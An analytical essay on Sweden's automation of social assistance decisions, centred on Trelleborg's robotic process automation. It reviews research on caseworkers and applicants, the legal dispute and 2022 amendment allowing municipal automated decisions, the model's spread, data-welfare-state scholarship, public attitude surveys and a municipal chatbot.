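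Stranz and colleagues provide better evidence about applicants' outcomes than the count of 450, because they examined what happened to applications. Their findings are a good reason not to assume that automation leaves decisions unchanged, but they don't show that it causes refusals. A comparison with similar municipalities that did not introduce RPA over the same period would make it easier to tell whether the software affected outcomes.

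### What municipalities did with the saved time

Trelleborg justified automation partly by saying that staff would have more time for people. Nordesjö, Ulmestig and Scaramuzzino (2024) examined this promise in *Saving time for activation or relationships?*. In 2021 they interviewed 17 managers, quality staff, caseworkers and job coaches in two municipalities with fewer than 50,000 inhabitants each. The study uses invented names for the municipalities, Västerby and Sydstad, so readers can't tell whether Trelleborg was one of them. Västerby's organisation resembles Trelleborg's, but many municipalities had borrowed from the Trelleborg model.

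Västerby used the time saved to process more cases. One caseworker said each of them had 150 to 170 households, compared with perhaps 30 elsewhere. New applicants met a job coach instead of a caseworker, ideally within a day. The coaches said they had "luxury time" with clients because they no longer had to discuss money. Caseworkers had largely stopped supporting applicants in person. They appreciated being able to refuse an application without a tense meeting, just as the caseworker in Trelleborg was glad to avoid angry applicants.

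Sydstad aimed for caseworkers to spend more time with clients, and managers set a target of 30% of working hours. The software there did much less, mainly transferring applications into the caseworkers' own system. One caseworker said the robot in itself had made no difference. The bigger gain came when the municipality stopped routinely asking for all documents. This also made it easier to build a relationship with applicants, because caseworkers no longer had to doubt their papers.

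Sydstad's caseworkers had to see every client once a month, including some they would rather have kept in touch with by email. They didn't always know what the extra meetings were for, and when they asked, managers told them they could work it out as they went along. One caseworker said she felt controlled.

Nordesjö and colleagues conclude that both municipalities used automation to increase the number of either cases or meetings, without necessarily improving the service. With only 17 interviews, they can't show how common this is. But the comparison does show that the same ambition to save time can lead to less contact between caseworkers and applicants in one town and more in another. Managers determined the amount of contact when they decided who should meet the applicants.

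### Applicants' own accounts

Researchers have recently begun to interview applicants too. *The distant, the capable and trustworthy, and the digitally skilled* (Nordesjö and Scaramuzzino, 2025) draws on 28 interviews with managers, quality staff, professionals and clients in two Swedish organisations that automate part of social assistance. The paper's summary doesn't identify the organisations, so it is again unclear whether Trelleborg took part.

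The three roles in the title describe the client that emerges when staff and applicants deal with each other through such a system. Nordesjö and Scaramuzzino argue that these roles serve the organisation's needs. An office with few caseworkers needs applicants who manage without much contact, one that has stopped checking most documents needs applicants it can trust, and one that takes applications online needs applicants who can use the form.

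The online form that Trelleborg's applicants had to complete in Swedish required similar qualities. The number of people seeking assistance at the municipality's help desk gradually fell. Applicants may have learned to use the form, but some may have turned to relatives or given up. Interviews with applicants could show which of these happened.

Trygged, Ranerup and Svensson (2025), in *The cost or potential of public value?*, interviewed ten clients in three municipalities of different sizes, which their summary doesn't name. They looked at the burdens of applying digitally: learning how the process works, meeting its requirements and coping with the stress. The clients reported both benefits and difficulties, though ten people are too few to show which was more common. The researchers recommend simplifying procedures, offering human help alongside the digital tools, and involving both clients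 and caseworkers in developing the systems, whereas Trelleborg had involved only its caseworkers.

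## Where Kaun places Trelleborg in Swedish public-sector digitalization

Trelleborg's software was unusual for a municipality but would have been fairly ordinary at a national agency. Authorities such as the Tax Agency and the Social Insurance Agency began using computers in the 1970s, according to the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation. More broadly, Kaun studies what happens when automation moves from such administration into services that depend on judging what a person needs.

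### Automated decisions at national agencies

In November 2019, Kaun and Gabriela Taranu sent a request to 321 agencies under the principle of public access to find out how common automated decisions were. According to Kaun's slides, they asked about all automated decisions that directly affect a person and use data about that person, including decisions made with RPA. They reported in their chapter for AlgorithmWatch that 213 agencies replied and only 15 of those said they used automated decision-making. Another 84 agencies didn't answer in time, and the researchers couldn't reach the remaining 24.

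The 15 agencies are about 7% of those that replied, but they may account for a much larger share of decisions, because the three furthest ahead, the Pensions Agency, the Social Insurance Agency and the Tax Agency, deal with a large part of the population. The count is also uncertain, since some agencies included only RPA while others included the algorithms of social media platforms they used to communicate. The survey seems to have covered only national bodies, since Sweden's municipalities alone number 290. If so, it doesn't show how common Trelleborg's approach was locally.

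The closest national parallel was at the Public Employment Service, where unemployed people in training programmes had to report on their activities every month. The agency had automated how it registered and evaluated these reports and decided whether support should continue. It had planned more automation before 2019, but that year's budget cuts of about 2.9 billion kronor made the need more urgent, and the agency laid off 1,700 employees. It also used software to rate companies that applied for subsidies to hire the long-term unemployed. An interviewee told Kaun and Taranu that caseworkers had few ways to challenge those ratings.

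The Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) examined automated decisions on parental benefit, income tax and learner's permits. The auditors found that automation had made the agencies more efficient, but they considered control and follow-up inadequate.

### The legal grey zone

National agencies have been expressly allowed to automate decisions since 2018, when a new Administrative Procedure Act took effect. Municipalities also had to follow the Local Government Act, which gives decisions to committees of politicians. A committee could delegate a decision to an employee, but the Act didn't mention software. Trelleborg and its lawyers thought the municipality could delegate to software too, but they were alone in this view, according to AlgorithmWatch.

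In a case description for Ruckenstein, Lomborg and Hansen's *Re-humanising automated decision-making* (2020), Kaun writes that Trelleborg preferred the term "decision support" mainly to stay within "a legal grey zone". This is her interpretation. The project leader had defended the term on the grounds that a civil servant judged whether an applicant could work. Kaun's explanation is still plausible, because the label made the software sound like something the law already allowed.

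The term "grey zone" may understate the legal problem. The Swedish Association of Local Authorities and Regions (SKR) later told its members in a circular, *Automatiserat beslutsfattande och ny lag om proportionella val i kommuner och regioner* (SKR, 2022), that municipalities had lacked legal support for automated decisions.

In *Robothandläggare i socialtjänsten* ("Robot caseworkers in social services"), Maria Arnelid (2021) describes three months she spent at SKR's offices and a workshop for municipalities she attended in January 2020. When one workshop participant said that the law only let a robot propose decisions, another replied that Trelleborg ignored this. An SKR employee then defended Trelleborg, saying it had made its own legal assessment and considered its position sound. This defence fits poorly with the label "decision support", because a municipality whose software only proposed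 decisions would hardly have needed its own reading of the law.

### The 2022 amendment

SKR asked the government in 2019 to change the law, and the government ordered an inquiry in January 2020. The resulting bill, *Val och beslut i kommuner och regioner* (Regeringen, 2022), aimed to give municipalities much the same opportunities as national agencies to automate decisions. Since 1 July 2022, chapter 6, section 37 of the Local Government Act has allowed a committee to delegate a particular case or group of cases to "an automated decision function" (*Lag om ändring i kommunallagen (2017:725)*, Svensk författningssamling, 2022).

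Under Section 38, a committee can't delegate decisions about individuals to a person or to software if they raise questions of principle or are otherwise especially important. Software also can't decide on procurement, on systems that let residents choose between approved providers, or on matters that nobody can appeal or that are open only to a legality review, a more limited form of appeal under the Local Government Act. A further amendment, *Lag om ändring i kommunallagen (2017:725)* (2023), added authorisation systems, another way of approving providers, to the matters software can't decide from 1 January 2024.

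These exceptions come mainly from the GDPR. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, but national law can allow them if it provides suitable safeguards. The government considered the safeguards in the Administrative Procedure Act sufficient, so it excluded matters to which that Act doesn't fully apply. In *En väl fungerande ordning för val och beslutsfattande i kommuner och regioner*, their response to the inquiry, the Lund University lawyers Persson, Wenander and Carlin were less sure. They pointed out that others had questioned this assessment and suggested considering further rules, especially on transparency.

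Sections 37 and 38 don't mention social assistance. SKR advises that automation suits decisions that follow clear rules and depend only on information the applicant has supplied, or perhaps has agreed to add. That describes an unchanged renewal fairly well, but not a judgement about whether someone has looked hard enough for work. SKR also notes that the Social Services Act gave children the right to express their views in matters concerning them, which it treats as an obstacle to automated decisions. This could complicate renewals for families with children, even if their income and rent haven't changed since last month.

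The government expected software to approve applications that met the requirements and pass the rest to staff, which is close to how Trelleborg divided the work in 2017. The government left the exact boundary between the two to those who apply the law. The amendment therefore removed the general obstacle but left open whether every type of renewal Trelleborg had automated would now be lawful, and whether the earlier decisions had been.

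Responsibility became clearer because the committee that delegates a decision must assess the risks, check how the system works and ensure staff can still handle cases manually. This arrangement is more convincing than Trelleborg's earlier reliance on a named official.

Several organisations that commented on the proposed amendment asked for access to source code and algorithms. The government left such rules out, saying they would concern the whole public sector. A municipality can therefore have clear authority to automate a decision even though the public has no clear right to a readable explanation of the program.

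Some municipalities were more interested in automating simpler decisions. Sundsvalls kommun's *Automatiserade beslut för elevresor* (2022) describes preparations to automate decisions on school travel. At the workshop Arnelid attended, an SKR employee suggested that parking permits might suit automation better than social assistance. But the law excludes residents' parking from automation because people can't appeal those decisions.

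### How the Trelleborg model spread

A 2019 SKR survey found that 36% of municipalities took applications for social assistance online and 8% used some form of automation. AlgorithmWatch reports that only Trelleborg automated the decision itself. Another 40% of municipalities planned to automate administrative work over the next few years. Arnelid, also citing SKR, reports that 17 municipalities had automated some of the processing by the end of 2019.

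Trelleborg was therefore a legal exception, but the practical difference may have been smaller. Vinge and Fjaestad argue in *Algorithmic Rule* (2025) that employees often find it difficult to reject a decision that software proposes, so the distinction between deciding and supporting a decision can matter little in practice. Simon Vinge is the union economist who complained about Trelleborg, so this is also an argument from one side of the dispute. It is strongest where a caseworker approves many proposals without opening the files, and much weaker where the software only copies an application into another system.

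Between 2016 and 2018, Trelleborg, SKR and the state innovation agency Vinnova ran a project to introduce the Trelleborg model in more municipalities, including Kungsbacka, where social workers resigned. The project began before Trelleborg used RPA for social assistance, so at first it must mainly have spread the reorganisation.

SKR then started a project in which groups of 12 municipalities met four times to get their automation going. It hired the consultancy PwC to lead the meetings. Both consultants Arnelid observed had previously been responsible for digitalization in Trelleborg, and they used much of the municipality's material. At the end of one meeting, participants rated their commitment from one to ten, and all but three chose ten, which meant being "100% ambassador". One of the municipalities had only 55 households on social assistance and three caseworkers, so it's unclear how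 much time a robot could have saved there.

Arnelid concludes that SKR's staff saw themselves as neutral facilitators but were also promoting a "utopia of automation". Her fieldwork supports this well. SKR was lobbying for the legal change while it presented Trelleborg as a good example and put municipalities in touch with suppliers. But she did not study whether municipalities benefited from automation.

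Nacka modelled its project on Trelleborg's and wrote 200 rules for financial support. It used the same UiPath software, on a platform from the Norwegian company Basefarm. Kaun and Taranu saw a wider pattern of private companies taking responsibility for important parts of the welfare system. Large national agencies can sometimes develop their own tools, but municipalities more often depend on outside firms.

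### The data welfare state

Kaun and Lina Dencik, co-director of the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University, had begun to connect such cases to a larger argument. In 2020 they edited *Datafication and the Welfare State*, a UC Press collection of articles on datafication, the turning of more and more of people's lives into data. They describe the digital welfare state as a new way of providing public services that is closely tied to digital infrastructure and brings new forms of control and support. In an interview about the collection, they argue that datafication brings in values that conflict with welfare-state values such as solidarity and universal access. They are particularly concerned about surveillance, commercial interests and profiling that treats social problems as individual risks.

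Trelleborg fits only part of this argument. It relied on a private supplier and fetched applicants' data from several agencies, but its software followed fixed rules and didn't predict anyone's behaviour.

*Fostering the data welfare state* (Andreassen, Kaun and Nikunen, 2021) discusses a Danish system that is a better example of profiling. It combined a survey of unemployed people with data such as age, ethnicity and benefit history to predict who would be out of work for a long time. Of the 16 municipalities that tested it, nine found it effective and seven found it stigmatising. When its prediction differed from a social worker's judgement, the social worker couldn't see why. In Trelleborg, someone could at least write down the rule in advance, though outsiders struggled to find it in the code.

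The same article sets out four conditions for a good "data welfare state". It should treat people justly and without bias, keep public services free from commercial logic, recognise people's different needs, and be transparent and sustainable. The researchers adapted these from an earlier account of Nordic media policy. The conditions are standards for judging a system rather than a description of how Nordic welfare works. Trelleborg would have a mixed result on commercial independence, because it owned its code but relied on a private company to write it.

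*The Data Welfare State*, Kaun's 2025 book with Anu Masso, develops the idea further. In a conference summary of the same title, Masso and Kaun (2025) say that hidden costs and difficulties for caseworkers increasingly cast doubt on the efficiency of welfare automation. The book's second chapter, "The Mundanisation of Algorithmic Public Services", uses Trelleborg to show how automation becomes routine. According to Assem Hemmat's *Book review* (2025), it also draws attention to the staff who make this possible. They do "digital care work" and "phatic labour", a term derived from phatic communication, which keeps people in contact more than it conveys information. The people at Trelleborg's help desk who guided applicants through the online form seem to have done this kind of work, which a calculation of the caseworker hours saved would not include.

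The book ends with three demands: no data welfare without real welfare, without a focus on people, or without public data infrastructures. In a review, Assem Hemmat, a doctoral student at Mid Sweden University, finds this conclusion overstated and would have liked a more grounded theory of how change might happen. Hemmat also criticises the authors for conflating automation, datafication, digitalization and computation. This objection matters for Trelleborg, where the online form, the agency database and the RPA had different effects. If an applicant can't fill in the form, the problem is digitalization, and it would remain even if a caseworker made every decision.

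Assem Hemmat also suggests that the real subject is a "labified" welfare state, since many of the projects are experiments that authorities never fully introduced. Trelleborg is partly a counterexample, because it used its software on real applications for several years. But by 2019 it was the only municipality known to have automated the decision itself, so it is weak evidence that a new kind of welfare state had arrived. Another criticism is that the book risks idealising welfare before automation and blaming data systems for older failures of bureaucracy. Svensson's finding that caseworkers already followed very detailed rules before they had robots gives this some support.

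### What people think of automated decisions

For the book, Kaun and Masso draw on a representative survey of 4,501 people in Estonia, Germany and Sweden. They examine whether people know about automated decisions, trust them and consider them suitable for different purposes. They also sort people into types, such as "informed sceptics" and "advocates of efficiency".

In 2023 Kaun, Masso and Anders Olof Larsson published an article on attitudes to automation in Estonia, Germany and Sweden. They found that people were generally unaware of their rights over the data they contribute to automated decisions, according to a Södertörn University press release carried by idw, a German science news service. Estonians and Swedes were more positive about automation than Germans. The researchers suggest that culture and trust in authorities could explain this, but the difference could have other causes.

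In *Automation scenarios*, Kaun, Larsson and Masso (2025) asked people about three uses of automation: sorting jobseekers into categories, assessing risks to children, and using facial recognition for predictive policing. They surveyed 1,500 people in Estonia, 2,001 in Germany and 1,000 in Sweden. These numbers add up to the book's total, so the paper and the book probably use the same survey. Attitudes varied with the type of welfare system and with individual characteristics. Kaun has also said that people are more critical of automation in policing and surveillance than in some other areas.

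None of the three scenarios closely resembles Trelleborg's system. Sorting jobseekers is the closest, but someone could reject that and still accept a program that checks whether their rent has changed. A sample of 1,000 Swedes would also include few people on social assistance, and those who need an automated decision to pay their rent may view it very differently from the general public.

### Chatbots and Kaun's current research

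Kaun's recent work looks at municipal software that answers questions instead of deciding applications. She and Maris Männiste wrote a chapter on chatbots for a book edited by Vinge and Fjaestad, which Vinge's union and FEPS published in November 2025. Kaun had previously analysed a complaint made by one of the editors.

The chapter examines Kringla, a chatbot in Södertälje, south-west of Stockholm. Kringla uses language processing to match questions to answers that staff have written in advance. It had about 200 conversations a month, compared with 1,800 emails and 7,500 phone calls. The manager was proud that around 30% of the conversations were outside working hours, though that is only about two a day.

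Södertälje presents Kringla as an AI chatbot, although Kaun and Männiste say that some definitions wouldn't count it as AI. The term "AI" helps Södertälje look modern, whereas Trelleborg had an incentive to call its software "decision support", which made it sound less powerful and easier to defend legally. The comparison supports Kaun's earlier argument that authorities describe technology in ways that suit them, this time with a case that involved no lawsuit.

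Kringla also moved some work from staff to residents. Chatbot users have to find the right keywords and know which authority handles their matter, whereas a caseworker could once help them work out which service they needed. The contact centre's staff had to maintain the chatbot, persuade colleagues that it was useful and take on administrative tasks from other departments. Kaun and Männiste argue that municipalities should start from what people need and involve them more in developing such systems. They also want public bodies to own the infrastructure and rely less on companies such as Microsoft.

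Kaun now leads Södertörn University's *Digital Vulnerabilities in Automated Welfare*, a project funded by the Swedish Research Council that runs from 2024 to 2028. It covers education, healthcare, social services and the media, and examines risks such as cyberattacks and bias. The researchers plan to trace citizens' "data journeys" through these services and to combine a survey with in-depth interviews. If the interviews include people on social assistance, they could provide the applicants' accounts that Kaun's study of Trelleborg lacked.
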